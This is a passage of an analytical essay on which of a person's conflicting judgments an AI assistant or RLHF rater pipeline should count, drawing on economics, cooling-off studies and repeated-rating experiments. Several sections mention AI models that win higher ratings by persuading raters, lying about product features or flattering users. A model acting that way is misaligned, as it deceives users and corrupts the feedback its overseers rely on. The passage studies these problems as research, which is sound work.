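In the childbirth case, it may be impossible to be both calm and fully informed. A doctor can explain the risks of an epidural to a woman beforehand, but can't make her feel the pain of labor. Having given birth before doesn't seem to solve this. Railton's version helps a little, because the informed adviser would know how much pain the actual woman was going to feel. But nobody can consult this adviser, so someone has to guess what the adviser would say.

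### Choices free of identifiable error

*Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008; journal version 2009) starts from the choices people actually make, to try to avoid guessing about hypothetical people. It counts one option as better than another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. If someone offered both an apple and chocolate sometimes picks the apple and sometimes the chocolate, neither counts as better.

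The rule excludes conditions that affect only the act of choosing, such as the order of items on a menu. Hunger counts because it changes what eating is like, no matter who chooses the food. Similarly, pain relief has a different value during severe labour than on an ordinary afternoon. A woman who refuses it in one situation and accepts it in the other contradicts herself only if her earlier refusal was meant to apply to the situation in which she later asked for it.

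Bernheim and Rangel then discard choices in which the person misunderstood the options. One of their examples is American visitors to Britain who look only to the left and step in front of traffic, even though they know the cars come from the right. Nobody would infer that they wanted to be hit. Evidence of a mistake can come from psychology, brain research or a simple test of what the person knew.

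A wrong forecast also counts as a mistake under this approach, so if the woman underestimated the pain, there is a reason to discard her refusal of pain relief. Her request during labour would be suspect only if the pain kept her from understanding the risks. The angry man's instruction is suspect if he misread a joke, but not merely because he was angry. If he understood everything and cared less about the friendship that evening, both of his judgments stand and the theory doesn't rank them. Bernheim and Rangel accept this kind of ambiguity because they don't want to overrule a person's choices without evidence of error.

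### What a person endorses on reflection

Another possibility is to ask which desire the person wants to act on. In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described people with desires about their own desires, such as an addict who craves a drug but wants to be free of the craving. *Recommended Selves* (2026) applies this idea to recommendation systems. Someone may click on celebrity gossip every night and wish they didn't, but a system that uses only click data can't detect that wish.

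This approach can distinguish between people who make the same choices. One woman may plan an unmedicated birth because it matters deeply to her, and regard asking for anaesthesia during labour as a temptation to resist. Another may have a mild preference against anaesthesia and feel no conflict about changing her mind. The angry man may be ashamed of his temper, or he may think it was time he stood up for himself.

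The difficulty is deciding when the person should reflect. A month after the birth, a woman may no longer remember the pain vividly, so her reflections could repeat the mistake she made beforehand. Bernheim and Rangel raise the more general problem that a person's choice about which of their judgments should count is itself a judgment, made at a particular time and in a particular state. If they make it in advance, it is another calm choice, so it can't neutrally settle whether calm choices deserve priority. Asking for a further judgment about that one only repeats the problem.

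### No hidden preference to recover

Infante and colleagues doubt that a true preference lies beneath the conflicting answers. They think much of behavioural economics relies on an imaginary "inner rational agent", a perfectly consistent chooser trapped inside a flawed human mind. Economists who try to correct for the flaws hope to learn what this agent wants, but have no psychological theory of how it would form its preferences.

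In one experiment, students who could choose between a mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12, while students who had just received the mug wanted $7.12 to give it up. The difference looks irrational, but that doesn't make either price correct.

Infante and colleagues test whether better reasoning would help by imagining Joe, who picks whichever of cake or fruit a cafeteria displays more prominently. They give him perfect memory, intelligence and self-control, but leave his feelings the same. Joe now knows exactly how much he would enjoy the cake and how much healthier the fruit is. If nothing in his reasoning settles how to weigh pleasure against health, he may still choose the more prominent one, and Infante and colleagues see no error in this.

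They accept that some choices are mistakes, such as paying more than necessary for identical electricity. Their argument applies where no outside standard ranks the options. *The Econ within or the Econ above* defends the search for corrected preferences by relying on structural rationality, which concerns how well a person's attitudes fit together. This defense requires no inner agent. Attitudes that fit together poorly can reveal a conflict, but the person could often resolve it by giving up either preference.

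Even without a hidden preference, there can be good reasons to favour one judgment. One is that the person made it in the state in which they will experience the consequences. This explains the usual reaction to both cases, because the man will mostly be calm while he lives with the loss of his friend, whereas the woman will feel the pain during labour. It isn't a complete rule, because the woman may also care for years about how she gave birth.

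The same consideration applies to the distressed woman whose partner has left. That night, she is a better judge of how comforting a reply feels than she will be a month later. This doesn't hold for whether to follow advice to sell the house, because she will live with that decision long after the shock has passed.

### Binding a later self

People who expect to disagree with themselves can try to decide beforehand which judgment should count. In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses has his sailors tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens without steering towards them. In psychiatry, a "Ulysses contract" is an agreement in which patients, while well, consent to treatment they expect to refuse when ill.

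According to *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (2026), people who foresee temptation value being bound by such commitments, as when someone leaves their credit cards at home before going to a casino, but people who face uncertainty prefer flexibility. A man who knows his temper might therefore tell his assistant to hold any angry message until morning, while a woman expecting her first child might want a birth plan she can change. She could also ask the midwife to remind her of the plan once and then accept her decision.

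Bernheim and Rangel treat advance commitments as a good guide in addiction. They argue that repeated drug use makes the brain mispredict rewards when the person encounters reminders of the drug, so choices made away from those reminders are more reliable. This argument depends on evidence of a specific malfunction and doesn't extend to every strong feeling.

They also offer a mathematical argument for early plans. If someone overweights immediate rewards, and analysts count only decisions that fix the whole spending plan at once, the best plan is the one the person would choose at the outset. But people can't choose the past, so nobody can observe what later selves would want for earlier ones. The outset has its special status because of this gap in the evidence, which doesn't show that the earlier self is wiser.

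One objection to advance commitments is that circumstances change. The friend might send a confession at midnight that makes ending contact urgent, and an assistant that follows last month's instruction would get in the way. Another objection is that someone has to decide whether the commitment applies. If the assistant treats every protest as more evidence of anger, the man has no way to show that he means what he says.

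A serious objection to relying on earlier judgments is that the earlier self may lack authority over the later one. Ronald Dworkin argued in 1993 that a person's earlier wishes should govern their care after they develop dementia, because those wishes express the values that shaped their life. Rebecca Dresser replied in 1995 that the patient may no longer hold those values and may be content in a way they had not imagined. The childbirth case supports the second part of Dresser's reply, because the women also misjudged a state they were not yet in.

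Commitments can fail in practice too. *The economics of decision-making in dementia care and related life-limiting illness* (Maksimovic, Grassi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 62 studies and lists the empathy gap among the ideas that help explain why advance care planning has variable results. In one experiment it describes, people making decisions for someone with dementia were likely to ignore a stated preference for life-sustaining treatment. When the patient's wishes were unclear, the decision-makers tended to follow their own.

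### When more thought makes a judgment worse

Several of these approaches assume that careful thought improves a judgment. In 1991 Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler reported an experiment in which students tasted and rated five strawberry jams that experts had already ranked. The average correlation between the students' ratings and the experts' ranking was 0.55 for students who simply tasted the jams and 0.11 for students who wrote down reasons for liking or disliking each jam before rating them. Wilson and Schooler suggested that people think of reasons that are easy to put into words and then adjust their opinions to match.

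Disagreeing with experts about jam isn't necessarily a mistake, though. Later satisfaction with a choice is a better measure, and Wilson and other colleagues used it in a 1993 experiment. Students chose a poster to take home, and those who had analysed their reasons were less satisfied with it a few weeks later.

Later researchers have found similar effects with other materials, but not for every kind of judgment. In 1999 Jamin Halberstadt and Gary Levine found that basketball fans predicted results less accurately after analysing their reasons. John McMackin and Paul Slovic reported in 2000 that giving reasons made people worse at judging how much others would like advertisements, but better at estimating quantities such as the length of a river. These experiments extended the idea behind the jam study but did not repeat it exactly.

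In 2006 Ap Dijksterhuis and colleagues reported that people made better complex choices after being distracted than after thinking consciously, but a large replication by Mark Nieuwenstein and colleagues in 2015 found no such advantage. The evidence is therefore a reason not to treat a written justification as proof of a better judgment, especially in matters of taste, but it doesn't count against thinking in general. A rater who must justify a choice between two sympathetic replies might switch to the one with more suggestions, because suggestions are easier to count than tact.

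### Changing preferences in AI alignment

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models the problem formally by letting a person's scoring of outcomes change, partly because of what the AI does. A developer then has to decide whether to maximise the earlier, current or later person's scores.

In one example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories and scores his first exposure at −100. That exposure turns him into a believer, and he scores each later one at +100. After three exposures the total is +100, so a system that adds up Bob's reactions as they occur will convert him. Counting only his final opinion would favor converting him even more. Counting only his initial opinion would protect him here, but if he had started as a believer, the same rule would keep treating him as one even after he changed his mind.

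Carroll and colleagues compared eight such objectives and found problems with all of them. Their most cautious proposal requires that

expected score with the AI ≥ expected score if the AI does nothing

for every set of preferences the person could come to have. This resembles Bernheim and Rangel's rule, since both withhold a verdict when the person's judgments conflict. It is safe for Bob, but only because the AI does nothing.

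They compare ordinary RLHF to maximising the final opinion, because raters judge a response after reading it. A model can therefore get higher ratings by persuading raters, even if they would not have approved of the persuasion beforehand.

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that developers should stop treating preferences as the target of alignment. They say that predicting what people would want if they knew more can handle changes that come from learning, but not a real change in values, which may leave the person no better informed. They propose training AI assistants to meet agreed standards for a good assistant. Such an assistant would understand a person's values, would help with hard choices without pretending to know the answer, and might dissuade someone who wishes harm out of anger.

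They also point out that raters usually judge whether a response is helpful or harmless, not whether they personally want it. This answers part of Infante and colleagues' challenge. If the instructions define a helpful reply as one that makes no false promises, a hurried rater who misses a false promise has made an error, even if the rater has no true preference between the replies. The instructions would still need to specify how to weigh comfort against advice.

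Other researchers try to help people form considered preferences before using them. *Compass* (2026) takes the view that users develop reflective preferences while using a social media feed and can't just state them on demand. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) recommends asking people for a judgment in the moment and again once its consequences are visible. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) uses guided conversations to turn people's values into preferences for training. The questions in these approaches help form the preferences, so a leading question could shape an answer that the system then treats as considered.

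Some tests assume which judgment should count. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) includes a rubric that checks whether a model abandons a user's long-term goal to satisfy a conflicting immediate preference. This makes sense for a student who wants to pass an exam but would rather watch television. In the childbirth case, however, the rubric would treat supporting a request for pain relief as giving in.

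### When a new instruction contradicts an earlier one

Carroll and colleagues describe a case an assistant could easily face. Alice has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to disregard that instruction and order fast food.

Existing rules for assistants deal mainly with instructions from different people. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that the company's models should follow the instruction with higher authority, which doesn't help when both come from Alice. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* describes an older version in which later instructions override earlier ones at the same level. That rule is simple and lets people change their minds, but it defeats Alice's original request, which was meant only to stop a later one.

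The approaches above would lead the assistant to act differently.

| Approach | What the assistant would do |
|---|---|
| Calm, informed preference | Keep refusing if only hunger has changed her mind, but order the food if she has learned that her health problem is gone |
| Choices free of error | Disregard either instruction if she misunderstood something when giving it; if both stand, leave the conflict unresolved |
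| Reflective endorsement | Ask which of the two wishes she wants to act on |
| No hidden preference | Treat both instructions as her own choices, and not claim that either reveals what she really wants |
| Carroll and colleagues' cautious rule | Do nothing that would be worse than inaction by any of her possible preferences, which probably means leaving her to order for herself |
| Good assistant | Remind her of her health goal and help her make an informed choice |

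Most of these approaches would at least let the assistant ask the man whether he wants to wait before sending the angry message. Waiting a few hours usually does little harm, but he can't make his friend forget the message once it's sent. Waiting during labour does cause harm, however, because a woman whose request goes unanswered for an hour spends that hour in pain.

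## Cooling-off periods and delayed judgments

An assistant that holds the angry man's message until morning gives him a cooling-off period, a delay before he makes a judgment or before it becomes final. The assistant might leave the whole decision until morning, send the message at once through an app that lets him delete it for a day, or accept the instruction tonight but ask him again before sending anything. If the developer wants him to rate the assistant's help, the assistant might ask for the rating only after he has seen how his friend reacts.

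| Design | If the person does nothing more | What it can remove |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting before answering | There is no answer | A passing emotion, or a lack of time to think |
| Right to reverse | The first answer stands | A passing emotion, if the person comes back |
| Confirmation at a second time | Nothing happens | A passing emotion, or a slip |
| Judging once the consequences are known | There is no judgment | A wrong prediction about the outcome |

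A delay can't remove a pressure that outlasts it. A rater who earns a bonus for matching the majority has the same reason to match it on Thursday as on Monday, and a misleading question is as misleading a week later. An emotion may also persist through the delay or come back. The woman whose partner left may sleep badly again the next night, so asking her 24 hours later could find her in the same state.

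### Ten minutes before answering an unfair offer

Economists often study anger with the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. People often reject low offers, although this costs them money.

In *Let me sleep on it* (Grimm and Mengel, 2010), 168 students in Maastricht played one round of the ultimatum game over 10 euros. After seeing the offer, half of the responders answered immediately and then filled in a questionnaire, while the other half spent about ten minutes on the questionnaire before answering. Those who answered immediately accepted none of the 1-euro offers and 16% of the 2-euro offers, compared with 66% and 75% among those who waited. The delay made no clear difference to how often responders accepted higher offers.

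Each group had only 42 responders, and only some of them received low offers, so these percentages rest on a small number of decisions. The direction is still clear (p = 0.0008 for all offers of 2 euros or less). In the questionnaire, some students answered questions about things like their favourite colour, others were given puzzles, and the rest answered questions about social justice. The topic made no significant difference. Since the students spent the wait on something else, the result fits fading anger better than careful thought about the offer, although nobody measured their anger.

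### An hour to think about a choice

A wait can also help when no strong emotion is involved. In *Waiting to Choose*, Imas, Kuhn and Mironova (2021) asked 122 MTurk workers to divide tasks between two one-hour work periods. Putting tasks off usually increased the total number they had to do, by as much as 50%. Workers who chose immediately put about 30 of a possible 40 tasks in the first period. Those who had to wait an hour between seeing the choice and making it put about 35 there, 17% more. In a laboratory version with 72 people, who couldn't use their phones or talk to each other, the increase was 14%.

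Another online group waited an hour before learning what the choice was, and chose much like the people who hadn't waited. In the laboratory, the wait also had no effect on people's scores on unrelated questions that have an obvious but wrong answer. The hour seems to have helped only with the choice people knew they were about to make. A rater who takes a break before opening a comparison may come back rested, but won't have thought about the two replies.

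Another group chose an hour ahead how to divide tasks between two work periods. They put only about one more task in the first period than the people who chose immediately, so time to think seems to have had a larger effect than planning ahead.

Imas and colleagues also tested a waiting period at a grocery store in Bukavu, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. They gave 258 customers a coupon for one bag of flour, which gained a bag for each day the customer kept it, up to five. Of the customers who could redeem it immediately, 25% took the single bag, compared with 9% of those whose schedule started a day later. But the first group could take the single bag without a return trip, while the second had to come back whatever they chose, so convenience may explain part of the difference.

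Time to think does not change every choice. Imas and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Steffen Andersen and others, who found that time for reflection affected neither giving nor cheating in laboratory games.

### A chance to change an answer

For *Cooling-Off in Negotiations*, Oechssler, Roider and Schmitz (2008) ran an online ultimatum game with 1,250 participants. Proposers could offer an equal split of ten units or keep eight and offer two. Responders answered immediately, and only then learned that they would get an email 24 hours later with a chance to change their answer. Some pairs played for cash, at one euro per unit. Others played for lottery tickets, which were worth one euro each on average but could win 500 euros.

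| Responders offered two units | Cash | Lottery tickets |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected at first | 40 of 94 (43%) | 31 of 112 (28%) |
| Rejected after 24 hours | 37 of 94 (39%) | 23 of 112 (21%) |
| Changed from rejecting to accepting | 9 | 11 |
| Changed from accepting to rejecting | 6 | 3 |

Oechssler and colleagues concluded that cooling off works when the stakes seem high, because only the drop with lottery tickets was statistically significant (p = 0.029). This is weak evidence because the test was one-sided, and a two-sided test of the same 14 changes gives a p-value of about 0.057. The drops of 7 and 3 percentage points also don't reliably differ.

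Waiting ten minutes before answering seems to have reduced rejections far more than reconsidering 24 hours afterwards. Rejections of 2-euro offers fell from 84% to 25% in Maastricht, while rejections in the online cash game fell from 43% to 39%. But the games also differed in other ways. More than half of the online players accepted the unfair offer immediately, which left fewer angry refusals to reverse. A fair comparison would randomly assign people to wait first or to reconsider later, with the same offers and the same length of delay.

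There are good reasons to expect a delay to have less effect once people have already given an answer. Oechssler and colleagues point out that people may be reluctant to change a decision they have made, so their results could understate what cooling off can do. In Deutsch and Gerard's line experiment, students who wrote down their answers were harder to sway. Reversing a decision also takes effort. About 7% of the online responders in the Oechssler study never went back to the decision page, and the researchers counted their first answers as final.

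Consumer law often relies on a right to cancel after the purchase. In the European Union, people usually have 14 days to withdraw from an online purchase. A buyer who regrets the purchase has to remember this right, contact the seller and often send the product back. Owning something can also make people value it more, as in the mug experiment. The share of buyers who cancel is therefore a poor measure of regret, because a low share may mean that most buyers are content or that many unhappy buyers never act. If there is a waiting period before the purchase instead, a buyer who loses interest does not have to do anything.

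### Handgun waiting periods

Some American states make people wait between buying a handgun and collecting it. *Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2017) analysed every change in these state laws since 1970 and estimated that waiting periods reduce gun homicides by about 17%. It found further support in a 1994 federal law that temporarily imposed a wait on some states. *The Case for Handgun Waiting Period Legislation* (Luca, 2020), a summary for legislators, estimated that waiting periods reduce gun suicides by 7% to 11%. In *Growing Evidence About the Effects of Gun Policies Provides Needed Information* (2020), the research organisation RAND judged that there is moderate evidence that waiting periods reduce firearm suicides and homicides.

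Schell, Smart and colleagues (2024) later found smaller and less certain effects in *State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality*. They estimated that waiting periods reduce firearm homicides by 1%, with a 95% interval from a 13% fall to a 14% rise. The earlier figure of 17% lies outside this range. For firearm suicides they estimated a 2% fall, with an interval from a 9% fall to a 6% rise. They assumed at the outset that a single law is unlikely to change deaths by more than about 20%, which pulls uncertain estimates towards zero.

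Two recent studies found larger effects on suicide. Hadah, Compta and Saffouri (2026), in *The Effects of Waiting Periods on Firearm Suicides in the U.S*, report a 12% fall in firearm suicides and no sign that people turned to other methods. They also report a 37% fall among white people, which is hard to reconcile with 12% overall because most Americans who die by firearm suicide are white. In *Mandatory gun purchase waiting periods lower suicide rates*, the data archive ICPSR describes a 2025 study by Arnold and Priestley that found a fall of about 5%, with the largest effect in counties at least 50 miles from a state without a waiting period. A delay probably works less well when people can easily avoid it.

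Waiting periods therefore may well prevent some suicides, but the size of the effect is uncertain, and the evidence that they prevent homicides is weaker than the 2017 estimate suggested. They could plausibly work by giving buyers time to cool off, since many suicide attempts are impulsive. But they can also prevent deaths by making a purchase less convenient, even if the buyer's feelings stay the same.

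### Judging advice after its consequences

Raters usually judge a reply before anyone has acted on it. Waiting for real consequences would be slow, and testing bad advice on real people could harm them. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) proposed simulating the consequences instead. A language model predicts what the user would do after the conversation and what would happen as a result, and the evaluator sees this prediction before choosing between two conversations.

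The main tests used chatbots that advise shoppers. A shopper might need a television with 8K resolution, for example, but only the chatbot knows the features of the three products on offer. With immediate feedback, the evaluator compares two conversations as soon as they end. With hindsight feedback, the evaluator first learns what the shopper bought and whether it had the required feature. During training, the language model Llama-3.1-70B played both the shopper and the evaluator and supplied 10,000 comparisons for each task. No human mood or deadline could affect these comparisons, so the experiment tests whether hindsight corrects false expectations, not whether it calms emotions.

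The researchers then had 200 people shop with one of two chatbots, one trained on immediate feedback and the other on hindsight feedback.

| Measure | Immediate feedback | Hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating just after the decision (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returns | 64% | 23% |

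Actual benefit is 0 if the shopper buys nothing and −1 if they buy a product without the required feature. If they buy a suitable product, it is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price they paid.

The first row of the table matters most for developers because it shows that people liked both chatbots about equally at first. A trial based on immediate ratings would not have revealed the problem, much as OpenAI's user trial did not reveal the flattery in GPT-4o. However, the shopping was artificial, since participants received their requirements from the researchers, read prewritten replies, and didn't have to live with the products.

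Liang and colleagues argue that the simulation doesn't have to be accurate to discourage lying. Suppose a shopper asks about a feature that a television lacks. An honest answer leads the shopper to buy nothing, which is worth 0. A false claim leads to a purchase worth −1, although it looks like +1 to an evaluator who believes the claim. If the simulator reports the wrong outcome 10% of the time, the false claim earns

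0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × (+1) = −0.8

on average, which is still worse than honesty. Lying would break even only if the simulator were wrong half the time. This argument requires that the chatbot's claims don't influence the simulator's errors, which a developer can arrange by keeping the conversation out of the simulator's input.

A weaker simulator did nearly as well in their tests. In training runs with Llama-2-7B as the chatbot, immediate feedback led to an average benefit of −0.71 for simulated shoppers. Hindsight feedback raised this to 0.18 with the large simulator and to 0.12 when Llama-2-7B simulated the outcomes itself. But these outcomes were easy to simulate, because a list of features determined whether each purchase succeeded.

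There is no such list for the woman whose partner left. A simulator would have to predict how she would feel weeks after reading each reply. If it wrongly predicted that reassurance always works out well, reply B would get the better rating in hindsight, as it did from the tired rater.

People judging in hindsight can also miss what a chatbot left out. Liang and colleagues describe a shopper who needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770, but the chatbot trained with hindsight mentioned only the more expensive one. The shopper bought it and found that it had the right racks. An evaluator who learns only about the chosen product cannot notice the cheaper one. Hindsight also doesn't protect people from a change in what they want. Bob, whom the recommendation system converted to conspiracy theories, would approve of his conversion in hindsight.

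### Asking raters again a few days later

A developer could test whether passing emotions affect preference labels during an ordinary project. The developer would mark the emotionally charged prompts, such as those about break-ups or abuse, before anyone rated the replies. Three days after the ratings, software would show the same raters 200 randomly chosen charged comparisons again, at the same point in the shift, with the replies' positions swapped and the first label hidden. It would do the same with 200 neutral comparisons to measure how often raters change their minds anyway.

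The developer needs to select the comparisons to repeat at random. If it repeated only those in which raters had chosen the warmer reply, every change would be towards the plainer one, even if raters were deciding by coin toss.

Suppose raters change 60 of the 200 charged labels, 40 from warm to plain and 20 from plain to warm. The warm replies lose a net 20 votes, or 10 percentage points. If changes in both directions were equally likely, a gap this large would appear only about 1% of the time. If the neutral comparisons show 30 changes, 15 in each direction, the shift is probably specific to charged prompts. This doesn't settle which set of labels the developer should train on. Finding no shift wouldn't show that the labels are unbiased, because raters who think the company wants warmth will choose warm replies on both days.

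The developer could test whether giving a first answer keeps raters from changing their minds by having them read another 200 charged pairs on the first day but judge them only three days later. If these labels favour the plain replies more than the repeated labels do, waiting before answering is the better design.

Dropout could distort the result, especially if the most distressed raters are most likely to quit. Suppose 14 of the 200 charged comparisons never get a second judgment, about the same share as in the online ultimatum game. The true shift is 17 points if all 14 raters would have switched to the plain reply, and 3 points if all 14 would have switched to the warm one. Reporting this range is safer than ignoring the missing judgments.

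Repeating 400 comparisons adds only 4% to the cost of a project with 10,000. Forgotten context is a minor problem for raters, who can reread the prompt, but a more serious one for users rating their own conversations. The distressed woman could reread both replies a week later but might not remember what she needed that night.

### Confirming a request that can't be undone

An assistant can sometimes avoid a delay by making an action reversible. If the angry man tells it to delete every photograph of his friend, it can move them to a folder that empties after 30 days. He immediately gets what he asked for and can still change his mind. This doesn't work for his message, because the friend may read it within seconds.

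For the message, asking him to confirm later makes more sense. The assistant could write the message, tell him clearly that it hasn't sent it, and offer to ask again at nine the next morning. It would then show him the exact text and ask whether to send, edit or delete it. If he didn't reply, it would send nothing. The wording should be neutral, since "Do you really want to throw away ten years of friendship?" would push him towards one answer. An immediate "Are you sure?" box can catch a wrong recipient, but it doesn't give him time to calm down.

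Some requests are too urgent for this. If the morning judgment is the one that should count, a rough rule is to suggest waiting when

chance of a change of mind × harm of an unwanted action > cost of waiting

Suppose one in five people would withdraw such a message by morning, an unwanted message does 50 units of harm, and waiting overnight does 2. The expected harm of sending the message now is 10 units, which is more than the harm of waiting, so the assistant should suggest waiting. If the man asks the assistant to block a stolen bank card, he is very unlikely to change his mind and a delay could cost him his savings, so it should act immediately.

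The delay also risks being paternalistic, because for each person it keeps from sending an unwanted message, it holds up four who would have sent theirs anyway. The assistant should therefore offer the wait once, so that he has a chance to reconsider, and send the message if he declines. Refusing after he has insisted would treat his decision as a symptom of his emotional state. The assistant has a stronger reason to hold the message if he set up the overnight rule himself, though he can still send it from his own phone.

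Waiting periods could also become less effective with repeated use. Imas and colleagues leave that question open, along with how long a wait needs to be. Someone who gets a confirmation request every morning may start approving the requests without reading them, so the assistant should save them for actions that person can't undo.

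## Asking again and correcting for the conditions of judgment

When a person changes an answer after a night's sleep, the developer has to decide what to do with the two answers. One option is to treat each answer as a measurement with some error, collect several and average them. How well this works depends on how long the errors last.

Suppose a rater scores how helpful a reply is. Some errors affect a single judgment, such as skipping a line. Others last a whole session, such as a bad mood that makes every reply look worse. If the rater scores the same reply R times in each of S sessions, the average score has

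error variance = session variance / S + item variance / (S × R)

where session variance measures the errors that last a session and item variance measures the errors that change with each judgment. With both at 1, four judgments in one session leave an error variance of 1 + 1/4 = 1.25. Four judgments in four separate sessions leave 1/4 + 1/4 = 0.5. A hundred judgments in one session would still leave 1.01, because the same mood affects them all.

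The formula assumes that errors in different sessions are uncorrelated. If the rater works under the same deadline all week and the session errors therefore have a correlation of 0.5, four sessions leave about 0.88 instead of 0.5. Adding sessions does not reduce a bias that is present in every one of them.

### Averaging one person's guesses

In 2008 Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked 428 people factual questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States, and then asked them, without warning, to guess again. The average of the two guesses was more accurate than either alone. Its error was about 6.5% lower than that of the first guess when the second guess came immediately, and about 16% lower when it came three weeks later. The formula predicts this if some errors last longer than a single sitting. A preregistered replication by Sara Steegen and colleagues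 in 2014 also found that averaging helped.

In 2018, Dennie van Dolder and Martijn van den Assem analyzed 1.2 million guesses from three competitions. Averaging a person's guesses improved accuracy, and improved it more when time had passed between them. But the average of many guesses from one person was barely better than the average of two guesses from different people. That would happen if about half of the variance in people's guesses came from errors that each person kept repeating.

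A developer who wants more accurate labels should therefore usually ask another rater instead of asking the same one again. Even so, good reliability can be expensive. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) compared people's preferences for responses in text and audio, and estimated that audio labels of moderate reliability cost three times as much as single ratings, and labels of good reliability nine times as much. A standard formula gives the same numbers:

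reliability of k raters = k × ρ / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

If one rater's reliability, ρ, is 0.25, three raters reach 0.5 and nine reach 0.75, which are common thresholds for moderate and good.

When two raters disagree, they may hold different views, or one may have chosen carelessly. Asking the same person again is more useful for diagnosis because it helps distinguish these cases.

### How often raters repeat their own answers

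Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, point out that annotation teams often rely on agreement between annotators as their main sign of quality, although annotators can all misunderstand a concept in the same way. Agreement also doesn't show whether each annotator would give the same answer again.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports the most relevant test. Participants compared pairs of AI replies to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT, and ten of them judged 75 pairs again three days later. They preferred the same reply in 51 cases (68%). The rate was 74% when they had first called one reply much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better, but a sample this small could easily produce that difference by chance.

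The other 32% included both reversals and answers of "about the same", which participants gave 18% of the time in the main data. Someone who gave that answer equally often and otherwise chose at random would pick the reply they first preferred only about 41% of the time, so even the slight preferences probably contained some information.

Ratings can be more stable when the question is narrower. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters scored pairs of responses on form, on meaning and overall, using a five-point scale. When they rated a pair again after a long delay, with the responses in reverse order, their scores changed by only 0.21 to 0.33 points on average.

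*Correction as Annotation* (2026) reports that one expert in medieval Latin made the same grammatical decision at least 99% of the time when labelling the same word sequences weeks or months apart. It treats this figure as an upper bound on consistency across the whole collection, since repeated phrases are the easiest to label consistently.

However, people can be inconsistent even when the question is factual. For *How Reliable is AI-Generated Audio Description?* (2026), experts marked errors in the same 90 descriptions of video clips twice. For Italian, agreement between the two rounds ranged from 0.66 for English-sounding phrases to 0.19 for missing names, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Only a third of the descriptions marked for a missing name in the first round got the same mark in the second. The experts probably overlooked some missing names rather than changing their minds about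 them, so a checklist might help more than averaging.

### A protocol for hidden repeats

A developer can learn more from repeats by bringing pairs back in several ways. The match rates below are invented.

| How the pair comes back | Labels that match the first one |
|---|---|
| Later in the same session, unchanged | 85% |
| Three days later, unchanged | 78% |
| Three days later, with the replies' positions swapped | 75% |
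| Three days later, with the question reworded | 70% |

The fall from 85% to 78% would suggest that something that lasts about as long as a session, such as mood or tiredness, affects the labels. Rewording lowers the figure by another 8 points, so the developer should work on the instructions before the positions. The 85% may be too high if raters remember their earlier answers, which would exaggerate the effect of the session. Detecting the 7-point difference with 80% probability takes about 480 repeats of each kind, or more if some raters are much less consistent than others.

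Repeats also add work, and *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) warns that this can make annotators careless, distracted or willing to relax their standards when tired. Repeats should therefore replace some new comparisons instead of lengthening the shift.

Raters should be able to say that they have no preference. Otherwise someone who sees no difference has to pick a reply anyway, and the developer can't tell that label from a real preference. The option also lets tired raters avoid making a judgment, so the developer should check whether they use it more as a shift goes on. It helps to include a few pairs of identical replies, where "no preference" is the right answer, and a few pairs in which one reply is clearly wrong.

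For each label, the software should record when the pair appeared, when the rater answered, how long the rater had worked since the last break, whether there was a deadline, and what the previous few prompts were about. Without these records, the developer might learn that labels change between days but not why. Basing pay on how often raters repeat their earlier labels would be a mistake, because it would reward them for remembering those labels or always choosing the longer reply.

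### Letting people revise contradictory answers

A developer can show a rater two of their conflicting answers and ask whether either was a mistake, instead of averaging them. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, studied this approach with choices between gambles for money. They first asked participants which rules they wanted their choices to follow. One such rule is transitivity, under which someone who chooses A over B and B over C should choose A over C. Participants had a stake in their answers because a rule they accepted could later be used to make a paid choice for them.

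Participants accepted the six standard rules about 85% of the time but then often broke them. When shown the conflicts, they changed their gambles to fit the rule in 47% of cases, gave up the rule in 13%, and left the conflict in place in just over a third.

People might revise their choices just to please the researchers or look consistent. To check this, Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered deliberately unappealing opposites of the rules, such as one requiring someone who prefers A to B and B to C to choose C over A. Participants accepted these only about 10% of the time and were more likely to abandon them later.

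*Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026) reanalysed the data one rule at a time. People revised their choices to fit the standard rule more reliably than to fit its opposite for only two of the six rules. One was transitivity, and the other was that someone who picks A from A, B and C should also pick A from A and B. A new experiment with 451 people tested only the second rule and confirmed the result, with smaller effects.

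The rule closest to repeated labelling says that someone who chooses A over B once should always do so. Bayle and colleagues found no evidence that people saw breaking this rule as a mistake. They suggest that people miss violations of some rules because the rules are too complicated, but this one is very simple. Perhaps people who are nearly indifferent see nothing wrong with choosing A on Monday and B on Thursday. The evidence is limited because very few people accepted the opposite rules, which left few cases for each comparison.

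A rater who has given conflicting labels should be free to keep both. The screen could show the two replies with both earlier labels and let the rater change either label, leave both as they are or report no preference. The developer should save the original labels, because a revision is a third judgment made under its own pressures. The developer could also show raters some pairs they labeled the same way both times, to measure how often they change a label just because someone asked.

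### Using response times to measure strength

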